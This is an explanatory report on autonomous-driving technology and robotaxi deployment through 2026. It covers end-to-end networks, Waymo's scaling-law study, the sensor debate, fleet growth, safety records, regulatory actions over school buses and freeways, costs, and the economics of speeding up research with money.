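Tesla and the start-ups Wayve and Waabi go further than Waymo, using "end-to-end" networks that take in raw sensor data and directly output driving commands. The idea dates to at least the late 1980s, when a Carnegie Mellon van called ALVINN steered with a small neural network that converted camera images directly into steering angles. In 2024 Tesla gave its customers a much larger end-to-end system, with the owner still responsible for driving.

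End-to-end networks are attractive because engineers don't have to decide in advance what information matters. Junior's planner treated a wrong label for a cyclist as fact, whereas an end-to-end network can retain the uncertainty about an ambiguous shape until it has to produce a driving command.

Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that the company had tried such networks and found that they could not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). His main objection is that they are hard to check. If a network outputs only a steering command, an engineer investigating a collision with a cyclist can't easily tell whether the network failed to detect her or got her speed wrong. Waymo trains its networks together, much as its rivals do, but also makes them output descriptions of objects and road layouts that other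 software can check.

Axios observes that the safety standards Waymo recommends favour the company with the longest record, and that rapid progress in AI could still prove Waymo wrong. Waymo has published no figures from its end-to-end trials, and its checking layer is partly learned, so it can also make mistakes. Still, Waymo's compromise seems sensible when a mistake can kill someone, because it keeps most of the advantages of joint training and gives engineers something to inspect.

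### Does more computing make a better driver?

Researchers had found that language models improve predictably as companies train them with more data and computing. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo tested whether the same is true of driving. They used 447,000 hours, or 5.6 million miles, of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They tested seven amounts of computing, the largest a little over 100 times the smallest.

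They measured each model's loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to what the road users really did. The best loss for a given amount of training computing, C, fitted this relation:

L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

Here a and b are fitted numbers, with b negative, and L∞ is a floor that more computing does not lower. Each tenfold increase in computing removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above the floor. The researchers suspect that the floor comes largely from their limited data and the simplified scene descriptions they gave the models, though it may also reflect how unpredictable people are.

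They also worked out how to divide a bigger budget between a larger model and more training examples:

best number of parameters ∝ C^0.63

best number of examples ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computing, the best driving model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. With the same amount of computing, a language model should be about 50 times as large as a driving model. The researchers suggest this is partly because driving data are repetitive, so a model needs more of them to learn less common manoeuvres.

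These scores are open-loop, meaning that the model predicts what happened in a recording and its predictions don't affect what happens next. A good open-loop score can mislead. One of the study's measures groups a model's predictions into 12 possible paths and counts only the one closest to what actually happened, but a car can follow only one path. Earlier studies had often found that better open-loop scores did not mean better driving.

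The researchers therefore tested the models in 30-second closed-loop driving simulations. Ten times a second, the model sampled 128 possible paths and the software chose one to follow. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Models trained with more computation failed less often, and their failure rate fell along a curve similar to the loss curve.

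Better open-loop scores meant better simulated driving within this family of models. Earlier studies had compared models with different designs, so both findings can be true. A company can probably use open-loop scores to compare small and large versions of the same model, but it shouldn't rely on them to choose between two designs.

Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a blog post about the study, claims that the closed-loop result suggests "real-world" performance can improve with more data and computing, and that developers can begin to know this "with certainty". The paper is more cautious, warning that its budgets cover too small a range to establish a power law for driving performance. It also cites engineers at Nuro, another self-driving company, who saw improvement with scale but found that their largest models had overfitted, or learned their training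 data too closely.

The failure count includes both collisions and excessive caution, so it does not show how much safer the larger models were. The data also include almost no rare dangers. At average American rates, 5.6 million miles of driving would result in about four reported injuries and probably no deaths.

One of the study's smaller results could make training data much cheaper. The researchers trained some models only on the other road users that Waymo's cars had recorded. Ten miles of this data were worth about as much for training as two or three miles driven by a safety driver. Each car records many others on a busy street, so a fleet records far more miles than it drives. All the recordings came from Waymo's sensors, though, and the ratio might be worse for another company's data.

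### Cameras alone, or lidar and radar too?

Tesla began removing radar from its new cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. The best argument for this is that people drive with their eyes. Cameras are also cheap, and every car Tesla sells can collect data with them. Elon Musk argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to decide which one to use when their readings conflict. *Building a Winning Self-Driving Car in Six Months* reports that a Mercedes team drove 100 km autonomously with only radar and cameras. This is some evidence that lidar is not essential, but it doesn't show that cameras alone are enough, and one drive shows little about reliability.

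Waymo argues that lidar, cameras and radar make up for one another's weaknesses. Lidar measures distance directly, while camera software has to infer it. Cameras can read signs and see the colour of a traffic light. Radar measures speed and works in heavy rain, fog and dust. Thirumalai told Axios that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with all three than with only one or two.

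That is the right kind of experiment, since it changes the sensors and keeps the company the same. But Waymo has given no numbers, and better visibility does not necessarily mean fewer crashes. In October 2024, American regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Four crashes are too few to establish a rate, and nobody has shown that lidar would have prevented them.

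Waymo's good safety record cannot settle the argument over sensors either, because its cars differ from Tesla's in many other ways, including their detailed maps, limited service areas and remote assistance. All six programmes that had opened a driverless service by the end of 2025 used lidar, but nearly every programme that tried to open one also used it. Extra sensors also don't help if the software doesn't use their data properly. Uber's car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, and still hit a pedestrian it had detected.

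The evidence favours using several types of sensor for now, mainly because companies have run driverless services with them for years. The case for using cameras alone depends on software continuing to improve, and one of the main arguments for it, the high price of lidar, largely no longer applies.

### Why not put a bigger model in the car?

Even if larger models drive better, time is the first limit on how large a model a car can use. A car at 30 miles an hour travels 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second and 13 metres in a second. A network with ten times as many parameters needs roughly ten times as much arithmetic for each prediction, so on the same chip it would either take ten times as long or evaluate a tenth as many possible futures. Waymo's vision-language model is already too slow to control the car in real time, so it only supplies hints to faster networks.

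A faster computer would help, but it uses power. An electric car that needs 250 watt-hours per mile uses about 3.1 kilowatts to move at 12.5 miles an hour, the average speed in Waymo's scaling data. A 100-watt computer would add 3% to that, and a one-kilowatt computer would add 32% before counting any extra cooling. Putting an extra $10,000 of computing in each of the 20,000 cars Waymo plans to have would also cost $200 million. A company could instead run the model in a data centre, but then a dropped connection could leave the car without a driver.

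Scaling makes the problem worse. By the formula of Baniodeh and colleagues, the best model for 100 times as much training compute is about 18 times as large, and the car's computer has to run it. Tesla has already run into this limit. In January 2025, Musk told investors that cars with the computer introduced in 2019 would need a new one if their owners had paid for Tesla's self-driving software.

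Companies can get round part of the problem with distillation, in which a large "teacher" model trains a smaller "student" to imitate it. Waymo's teacher models are too big to run in its cars, so the cars use student models. A company can also train a small model for longer than is optimal under the formula, which uses extra computing in the data centre but reduces the computing needed in each car. Or it can sample more possible futures from a small model. Baniodeh and colleagues found that this worked up to a point, after which a larger model made better use of the same computing.

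### Where the advances came from

The table gives the main origin of each advance, though most have mixed origins and driving programmes usually had to adapt what they borrowed. It also gives the earliest well-documented use on the road, because companies rarely publish when they began using a method in their cars.

| Advance | Main origin | Use on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning 64-beam lidar | Driving programmes: Velodyne, after the DARPA races | 2007 on a closed course, public roads by 2011 |
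| Lidar maps accurate to about 10 cm | Driving programmes: Stanford and others | By 2011 |
| Deep networks for perception | General AI research | Mid-2010s |
| Graphics chips and their successors | Video games, then data centres | Mid-2010s |
| Much cheaper lidar | Driving programmes, then carmakers buying it for driver assistance | From about 2017 |
| Transformers for prediction | General AI research, adapted by driving programmes | Waymo's MotionLM dates from 2023; first use in its cars not public |
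| Closed-loop simulation | Driving programmes | Used off the road, for training and testing |
| Large end-to-end driving networks | Driving programmes, using methods from general AI research | 2024, in Tesla's supervised system |
| Vision-language models | General AI research: Google's Gemini | By December 2025, at Waymo |
| Simulators that generate new scenes | General AI research: Google DeepMind's Genie 3 | Used off the road, announced by Waymo in February 2026 |

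## How far have robotaxis spread, and what limits them?

By December 2026 Waymo was selling driverless rides in 15 American metropolitan areas, though it no longer offered them on freeways. The first five were Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo added Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando by the end of February 2026, and Nashville, Las Vegas, Denver, San Diego and Tampa later that year.

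### Rides, cars and square miles

Waymo's weekly rides multiplied well before its list of cities grew. They rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* gives about 50,000 for May 2024 and more than 500,000 for early 2026.

The number of cars is harder to follow. Waymo does not disclose its fleet sizes, as Herger (2026) complains in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. But it owns all its cars, so its safety recalls give a rough count. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, estimated the fleet at 2,000 in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, the document that opened an inquiry in October 2025. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars two months later, by the NTSB's count, and nearly 3,900 in June 2026, according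 to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Stumpf puts the October fleet at roughly 4,000 in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

The table also draws on Hong's *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026) and TechCentral.ie's AFP report, *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*.

| Date | Metropolitan areas | Rides a week | Cars | Source for rides or cars |
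|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | No figure | No figure | None |
| May 2023 | 2 | 10,000 | No figure | eWeek |
| May 2024 | 3 | About 50,000 | No figure | UA.News |
| April 2025 | 4 | 250,000 | No figure | eWeek |
| October 2025 | 5 | No figure | About 2,000 | NHTSA |
| December 2025 | 5 | No figure | 3,067 | NTSB |
| February 2026 | 6, then 10 | Over 400,000 | No figure | Hong |
| March 2026 | 10 | Over 500,000 | No figure | UA.News |
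| June 2026 | 11 | No figure | Nearly 3,900 | CBS News |
| October 2026 | 15 | Over 500,000 | About 4,000 | TechCentral.ie; Stumpf |
| December 2026 | 15 | No newer figure | No figure | UA.News |

Robotaxis may serve only a small part of a metropolitan area on this list. Waymo says its cars cover 24 square miles in Las Vegas. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that they covered 210 square miles in Los Angeles before an expansion in November. That area is about a twentieth of the county. The expansion was part of a larger one that added nearly 250 square miles across five regions in about a week.

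### A million rides a week

Waymo will almost certainly miss its goal of a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. Weekly rides rose fivefold in the year to May 2024, fivefold again by April 2025 and only about twofold by March 2026. Waymo has not published a higher count since then. AFP reported in late October that the company still held to the goal, but gave the current figure as "more than 500,000", the same as in March.

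"More than 500,000" is a minimum, so the real number could be much higher. California's figures help because the state's Public Utilities Commission requires Waymo to report its rides. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates about 357,000 rides a week for September, a record, but only 8% above April's peak of 330,400. If Waymo was giving just over 500,000 rides a week nationally in the spring, roughly 170,000 of them were outside California. With California at its September level, Waymo would need about 643,000 rides a week in other states to reach a million nationally, nearly four times as many as in spring.

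Waymo's fleet is also too small for a million rides a week. Its 4,000 cars give 500,000 rides a week, or about 18 per car each day. Reaching a million would take either twice as many cars or 36 rides per car each day, which is one every 40 minutes around the clock with no time off for charging. Waymo reportedly planned to have 8,000 cars by the end of the year, but in mid-October it had about ten weeks left to double its fleet. The loss of freeway trips in November made the goal harder to reach.

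eWeek had projected the growth of 2023 to 2025 forward and arrived at a million rides a week by early 2026. The actual figure in February was a little over 400,000. Waymo also said that month that its new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. By December it had added nine American metropolitan areas to the six it had then, and was still testing in London and Tokyo.

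### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Tesla announced on 2 December 2026 that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. The company did not say whether that total includes trips supervised by a Tesla employee or testing before paid rides began, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Without that breakdown, nobody outside Tesla can tell how many of the miles were driverless. Waymo covers 10 million driverless miles in about two and a half weeks.

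Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars. Robotaxi Tracker, a site that relies partly on public sightings, now counts more than 1,300 Tesla robotaxis, mostly in Texas and Florida. Some are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. Cybercabs run in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to add Miami on 12 December. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after its Austin launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

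Amazon's Zoox began offering free robotaxi rides in Las Vegas in 2025, using a box-shaped vehicle with no steering wheel. NHTSA had granted the vehicle an exemption for demonstrations from the usual design standards, but Zoox still needed further approval to charge passengers.

In China, Baidu told investors in November 2025 that it had reached 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, the level Waymo had reached that April. Pony.ai and WeRide ran smaller fleets. The Chinese companies' figures are self-reported, as are Waymo's national figures.

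### A very small share of American driving

Waymo's cars had driven 96 million driverless miles by June 2025, according to EVMagz, and 271.3 million a year later. The difference is about 175 million miles. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so:

175 million ÷ 3 trillion ≈ 0.006%

That is about one mile in every 17,000. Mileage in Los Angeles alone quadrupled over the year to 67 million, so the share is rising fast. But even 20,000 cars, each driving as far as today's do, would account for only about one mile in 3,000.

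Robotaxis drive many of these miles without a passenger. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. If the same share held nationwide, driverless miles with a passenger would make up about one in 30,000 miles driven.

### What Waymo's safety figures cover

Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers covers driving up to the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and it includes crashes whoever was at fault. The rates behind it are 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for people, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Multiplying the difference by the distance gives the total that Waymo publishes:

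(3.77 − 0.67) × 271.3 ≈ 841 fewer injury crashes

Waymo says this means at least 841 people avoided injury, assuming one injured person per crash. The reduction was 93% for crashes with pedestrians and 86% for those with cyclists. It was larger still at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury collisions with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404.

The safety comparison depends on the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles, built its benchmark from police-reported crashes and total mileage in state records, matched to Waymo's driving by vehicle type, road type and location. It counted Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and used mileage supplied by Waymo.

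This method is reasonable, and much better than comparing Waymo with the whole country, but it has limits. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or on the phone, so a car can beat it and still be worse than a careful, sober driver. Waymo also built its benchmark for surface streets, so the results don't cover freeways, where regulators have since found the most serious faults.

The peer-reviewed version covers about a fifth of the present mileage, and the later figures are company updates. The insurers' institute IIHS also found a lower crash rate, so the result is unlikely to be an artefact of the company's own analysis. California's records also support this result. Waymo reported 201 collisions to the state in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact, however slight, down from 291 in the second. The third-quarter rate was 6.0 per million miles, the lowest of the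 seven quarters the state has published in this form.

In Los Angeles County, crashes involving Waymo cars tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per mile had fallen every year since 2023. The newspaper also found that about 80% of the county's reported crashes in 2026 caused no apparent injury and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious one.

Waymo's latest data are good evidence about serious injuries, with 55 fewer crashes of that severity or worse than the human benchmark, but they still cover too few miles to be strong evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. Waymo's method rightly counts such crashes regardless of fault,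 because the human benchmark does too, but with so few deaths, one crash like this could change the result.

### School buses

Injury statistics leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for one. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the Austin school district recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In one of the Austin violations, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was still crossing.

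Waymo's cars could usually recognise a school bus. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described a fault in which cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo changed the software and recalled the fleet that December. It considered the change sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

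The fix did not work well enough. Most of the incidents NHTSA knows about happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had updated every affected car. The NTSB is investigating two from January 2026, one involving a bus on a special-needs route. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began a second inquiry, this time into whether the recall had been adequate.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can break the rule without getting a citation.

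Another inquiry concerns a child whom a Waymo car struck near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. Waymo told NHTSA that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. A human driver might well have hit the child too, perhaps harder, so this case is weaker evidence about Waymo's software than the school bus cases, in which the cars had time to respond correctly and a simple rule to follow.

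### Weather and roads

Nearly all of Waymo's cities are warm. Denver is the only one of the 15 with regular heavy snow, and service there opened in September, so its first winter of public service has barely begun. On the same day in November 2025, Waymo named Tampa, New Orleans and Minneapolis as future cities. It opened in Tampa just over nine months later but has not yet opened in the other two. Snow could explain the wait in Minneapolis but not in New Orleans.

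Rain has caused problems even in cities where robotaxis already operate. Waymo's cars could slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it, according to a recall notice from NHTSA. As an interim fix, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026. In May it still had to pause service in parts of Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. Tighter limits on operating conditions keep a car out of danger only if the car or remote staff notice when conditions exceed those limits.

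Waymo has had the most trouble on freeways. It began offering driverless rides on them in California in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026, after cars had driven into construction zones. According to NHTSA's notice, the fault could let a car enter a closed zone and "continue driving at speed". One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

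Waymo resumed freeway rides at the end of July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

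Waymo's freeway system was not ready. The November incidents happened after Waymo had already made corrections for the same fault. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Arizona, Florida and Texas, where California's order did not apply, and put specialists back behind the wheel for testing. One could still argue that the DMV was holding back a system that was already safer than people. Waymo points out that the construction incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Human drivers also sometimes enter closed lanes, and the DMV did not compare the two rates.

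Waymo also loses rides under the ban. During the first pause, California trips fell to an average of about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June. They rose 24% in September, when freeways were open again. Hubbard is cautious about the cause because trips also grew longer for other reasons, probably including airports and a larger service area.

### Opening a new city

In each new city, Waymo first sends cars with people at the wheel to map the streets and test the software. It then runs the cars without drivers, at first only for selected riders. Critics have long expected this preparation to confine robotaxis to a few places, because each new city seems to require repeating it.

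Waymo opened ten metropolitan areas in about nine months of 2026, after opening five in the previous six years. The period when only invited riders could use the service also got shorter, from nearly eight months in San Antonio (February to October) to six weeks in San Diego and Tampa (1 September to 14 October). Preparing a new city still takes months, but Waymo can prepare several at once, so the work delays each opening without limiting the total number much.

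Launching robotaxis may take longer abroad. Waymo announced in October 2026 that it planned to launch in Toronto, with its first riders in 2028. It hopes to reach Madrid in 2027. Different road signs, snow in Toronto and new regulators could all contribute to the wait, but Waymo has not said how much each one adds.

Mapping each new city probably did limit expansion in the early years, when Waymo had to find out whether software used in Phoenix would work on San Francisco's hills. The software has since worked well enough in new cities that mapping looks more like a routine part of entering one.

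### Remote assistance and the power cut

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides and once every 206 miles. At 12.5 miles an hour, the average speed in Waymo's training data, a car would drive for over 16 hours between these stops. Boss, the winner of DARPA's 2007 race, might have needed help about every 80 minutes. By these estimates, Waymo's cars need help about a twelfth as often on far harder roads, although the state's count may miss questions that staff answered while a car kept moving.

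Hubbard found the rate per mile unchanged from the previous quarter, so remote help grows with distance driven, including empty miles. The average workload seems small. The California total comes to about 73 stops an hour, which one or two people could in principle handle if each stop took one minute, a figure chosen only for illustration. Waymo needs many more staff than that because requests come in bunches, from different cities and at all hours.

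On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped in the road, some blocking other traffic at junctions, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a person to confirm. With so many lights out at once, the requests piled up faster than staff could answer them.

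Suppose 500 cars each request help once within ten minutes, and each request takes a minute to answer. Handling them all in those ten minutes would keep 50 people constantly busy, compared with one or two on an average day. Remote assistance works well when cars get stuck one at a time for unrelated reasons. When a single event leaves the whole fleet stuck, every car needs help at once, just when stopped cars cause the most trouble. An earthquake or a mobile network failure could have this effect.

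The power cut showed that Waymo's system was ready only for normal days. Waymo can hire more remote staff for outages or teach its cars to rely less on them. Teaching the cars is better, because a car that can handle a junction without working traffic lights doesn't have to wait for remote help. Most of the time, though, remote assistance has helped robotaxis progress.

### Costs and losses

Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of "Other Bets", a division that also includes an internet business. In the third quarter of 2026, the division took in $372 million and made an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier.

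If Waymo gave 500,000 rides a week, or 6.5 million in the quarter, the division lost about $315 per ride. That figure is nearly useless for judging the service, because it includes other businesses and all of Waymo's spending on research and new cities. The division's revenue is also a poor guide, because it grew by only 8% over the year while Waymo's California rides grew by 53%. Either fares fell a lot or another business in the division shrank.

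Empty miles add to the cost of each robotaxi ride. Waymo's California cars drove 33.3 million miles in the quarter for 4.08 million rides, or about 8.2 miles per ride, while the average passenger travelled 4.25 miles. The company pays for electricity, tyres, cleaning and remote help over all 8.2 miles. Human taxi drivers also cruise without passengers, but they bear part of that cost in their own time. The share of Waymo's miles that carried a passenger rose from 45% to about 58%, then fell to 52%.

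Waymo has not published what its cars cost. Its newest model, the Ojai, is cheaper to deploy than its Jaguars, according to the Los Angeles Times. If each new car cost $100,000, a figure used only for illustration, the 16,000 that Waymo wants to add by the end of 2027 would cost $1.6 billion, less than a third of the loan it took out in October.

Losses have not slowed the rollout so far. Alphabet made $40.6 billion in operating income in the same quarter, about 20 times what Other Bets lost. A company without such a parent would have had to slow down long ago. The losses show that the service is not yet a mature business, even where the driving is good. The most important figure would be what Waymo makes or loses on an extra ride after the cost of the car and staff, which only Waymo knows.

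### Vehicle supply

Waymo buys its cars and fits them with its own computers and sensors at a plant in Mesa, Arizona. The Ojai, which comes from the Chinese carmaker Geely's Zeekr brand, began carrying riders in three cities in 2026. Hyundai has said it will make "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5s for Waymo. Hyundai is probably the safer supplier, because American restrictions on Chinese technology in connected cars could interrupt deliveries from Zeekr.

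Recall counts suggest that Waymo's fleet barely grew between June and October 2026, from nearly 3,900 cars to about 4,000, although both numbers are rounded. A shortage of cars probably wasn't what limited ridership, because a company short of cars would normally keep the ones it had busy, and in California the share of empty miles rose over the summer. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been driving empty cars in areas it planned to open, or that cars may have been badly distributed while freeways were only partly open. If the first or third explanation is right, more cars would not have brought many more riders that summer.

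Supply will matter more in 2027, because the plan for 20,000 cars that DiMauro reported requires adding over 1,000 a month. Waymo's fleet took years to reach 4,000. If demand and software keep up, factory output could become what limits growth.

### State and national rules

California requires one permit from the DMV to operate driverless cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. In mid-August 2026 the commission approved a large expansion for Waymo, which included San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo opened in San Diego about two weeks later. It had evidently already prepared, so the state probably did delay the service there, though outsiders can't tell by how long. Waymo still had no public service in Sacramento in December.

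Waymo's filing with California now lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 in five. The state permits Waymo to operate in a much larger area than it serves, so state permits are not the reason its cars are limited to a small part of those counties.

Waymo cannot yet serve Los Angeles airport because Los Angeles has tied its approval to the opening of a new passenger train, which has been repeatedly delayed since 2023 and will open in February 2027 at the earliest. Waymo's cars can already handle airports, as they do in Las Vegas and San Antonio, so better software would not have started the service any sooner.

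Texas and Florida impose fewer restrictions, and they host seven of Waymo's 15 metropolitan areas and most of Tesla's fleet. Both the lighter rules and the warm weather evidently attract operators, so it is hard to say how much of the pattern comes from the law. National design standards have mattered more for vehicles without a steering wheel, and they kept Zoox from charging for its first rides. Waymo avoided that problem by using cars with ordinary controls.

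Regulators have otherwise acted mostly after something went wrong. The freeway ban and the recalls all followed faults on public roads. In the school-bus and construction-zone cases, Waymo's first fix had not been enough.

### Public opposition

Some officials in San Diego objected to Waymo's arrival and asked the state for more say over when and where its cars can run. Residents also complained that the cars were taking up public charging stations. Waymo still extended its service north to La Jolla within weeks.

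Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to data from Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*). The timing alone can't show that Waymo was the cause, since drivers' earnings also depend on how many other people drive and on what Uber and Lyft pay. But a successful robotaxi company will take work from drivers, so they have good reason to organise against it.

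Their opposition has not yet closed any of the 15 markets. It could have more effect in cities still deciding whether to allow robotaxis, particularly if Waymo keeps repeating mistakes it has told regulators it fixed.

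## Did the money bring the date forward?

The missed dates show that many companies forecast badly, but not whether their spending saved time. Suppose a company promises robotaxis for 2021 and opens a service in 2026. If it would have opened in 2035 with a tenth of the money, the extra spending saved nine years, even though the forecast was five years off. If it would have opened in 2026 on the smaller budget too, the extra spending saved no time. The public can't tell these cases apart because it sees only the promised and actual dates, not when the service would have opened with less money.

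The same gap weakens the argument that the money brought the date forward. Waymo spent billions of dollars and then opened a service in Phoenix, but it might have opened just as soon on half the budget. Testing this would require running the project again with less money. Scherer (1966) observed in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* that researchers can seldom repeat a development project under controlled conditions, so the evidence has to be indirect.

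### How much of the work can money divide?

Timeline compression is the calendar time to a goal that extra spending saves, compared with what would have happened without it. A simple model splits a project into work that money can speed up and work that it can't:

T = A + B/s

T is the number of years to the goal. A is the number of years taken by steps that must be done one after another, whatever the budget. B is the number of years the divisible work would take on a baseline budget, and s is spending as a multiple of that baseline. Raising spending from the baseline to s times the baseline brings the date forward by B × (1 − 1/s) years.

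With A = 10 and B = 6, the project takes 16 years on the baseline budget. Doubling the budget cuts that to 13 years, and multiplying it by ten cuts it to 10.6. No budget can save more than six years. But a project with A = 2 and B = 14 would also take 16 years on the baseline budget, and ten times the money would cut that to 3.4. Someone who has watched only one 16-year project can't tell which kind it was.

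Two comparable projects with different budgets would settle the matter, because they give two equations:

B = (T₁ − T₂) ÷ (1/s₁ − 1/s₂)

Pony.ai took seven years to open a driverless service and Cruise took nine. Cruise's losses in 2022 and 2023 were about 17 times Pony.ai's research spending. If those two years represent the whole period, B is (7 − 9) ÷ (1 − 1/17), or about −2.1 years. A negative amount of work is impossible, so the two companies must have differed in other ways that mattered more than their budgets. Internal records of how long engineers waited for test results, vehicles and permits could also be used to estimate A, but outsiders don't have them.

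### What economists know about buying time

In the early 1960s F. M. Scherer and M. J. Peck studied how American weapons programmes traded money for speed. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recalls the ways they found to save time. A programme can assign more people, although each addition helps less than the last. It can start a later stage before it has all the information from an earlier one. It can also try several approaches at once, as the atomic bomb project did when it began with five ways of making bomb material.

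He also retells an example by the economist Richard Nelson. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of being a good design that needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor and needs $100 million and 50 months. If the air force builds n prototypes at the same time and continues with a good one if it has one, the expected time in months is:

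40 + 30 × 0.6^n

| Prototypes at the same time | Expected months | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | $90 million |
| 2 | 50.8 | $88 million |
| 3 | 46.5 | $90.8 million |
| 5 | 42.3 | $103.9 million |

The second prototype saves both time and money, because it makes an expensive poor design less likely. Beyond the second, the air force pays more for each month saved, and it can't get below 40 months, the time it takes to build a good prototype and finish it. Trying up to three prototypes one after another would be cheaper, at $80.4 million, but would take 65.7 months.

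Scherer's 1966 model covers projects with many possible approaches, each unlikely to work. With 60 approaches that each have a 5% chance of working, trying them all at once costs about three times as much as spreading them over 25 periods, since an early success makes the rest unnecessary. Trying them all at once also means engineers can't use the results of one approach to improve the next. That is a serious drawback for self-driving cars, where engineers learn what to fix from the last version's failures.

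These results are calculations, and measurements are scarcer and less direct. *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) used time and cost curves for 29 product innovations to compare how long the projects took with how long the most profitable schedule would have taken. The comparison depended on managers' estimates. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, a study of 20 projects to build factories abroad with American technology, measured elasticity, roughly the percentage by which cost rises when a project takes 1% less time. Elasticity was higher for technology that nobody had yet commercialised, which suggests that rushing the first robotaxi may be especially expensive.

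In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, Dierickx and Cool (1989) argue that a company that spends on research at twice the rate for half the time ends up with less know-how than one that spends steadily. They call this "time compression diseconomies" and compare it to cramming a two-year business degree into one year, and to an English lord's lawn that needs five centuries of mowing. They made no measurements of their own and cited earlier work by Scherer and Mansfield.

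If they are right, B/s is too optimistic. With B/√s instead, a form chosen only for illustration, ten times the money would cut the 16-year project to 11.9 years rather than 10.6.

Some practitioners doubted there was any trade-off between speed and cost. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted to economists that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. He had a point about very slow projects, where managers keep spending money on offices and staff while little gets done. Most of this research concerns weapons, factories and manufactured goods, so it makes diminishing returns likely for robotaxis but gives no usable estimate of their size.

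### Did the richer programmes arrive sooner?

Money did not reliably bring the launch date forward, since Apple spent heavily and never opened a service. Total budget is a misleading measure here, though, because a slow programme has more years in which to spend, so lateness can cause high spending as well as result from it.

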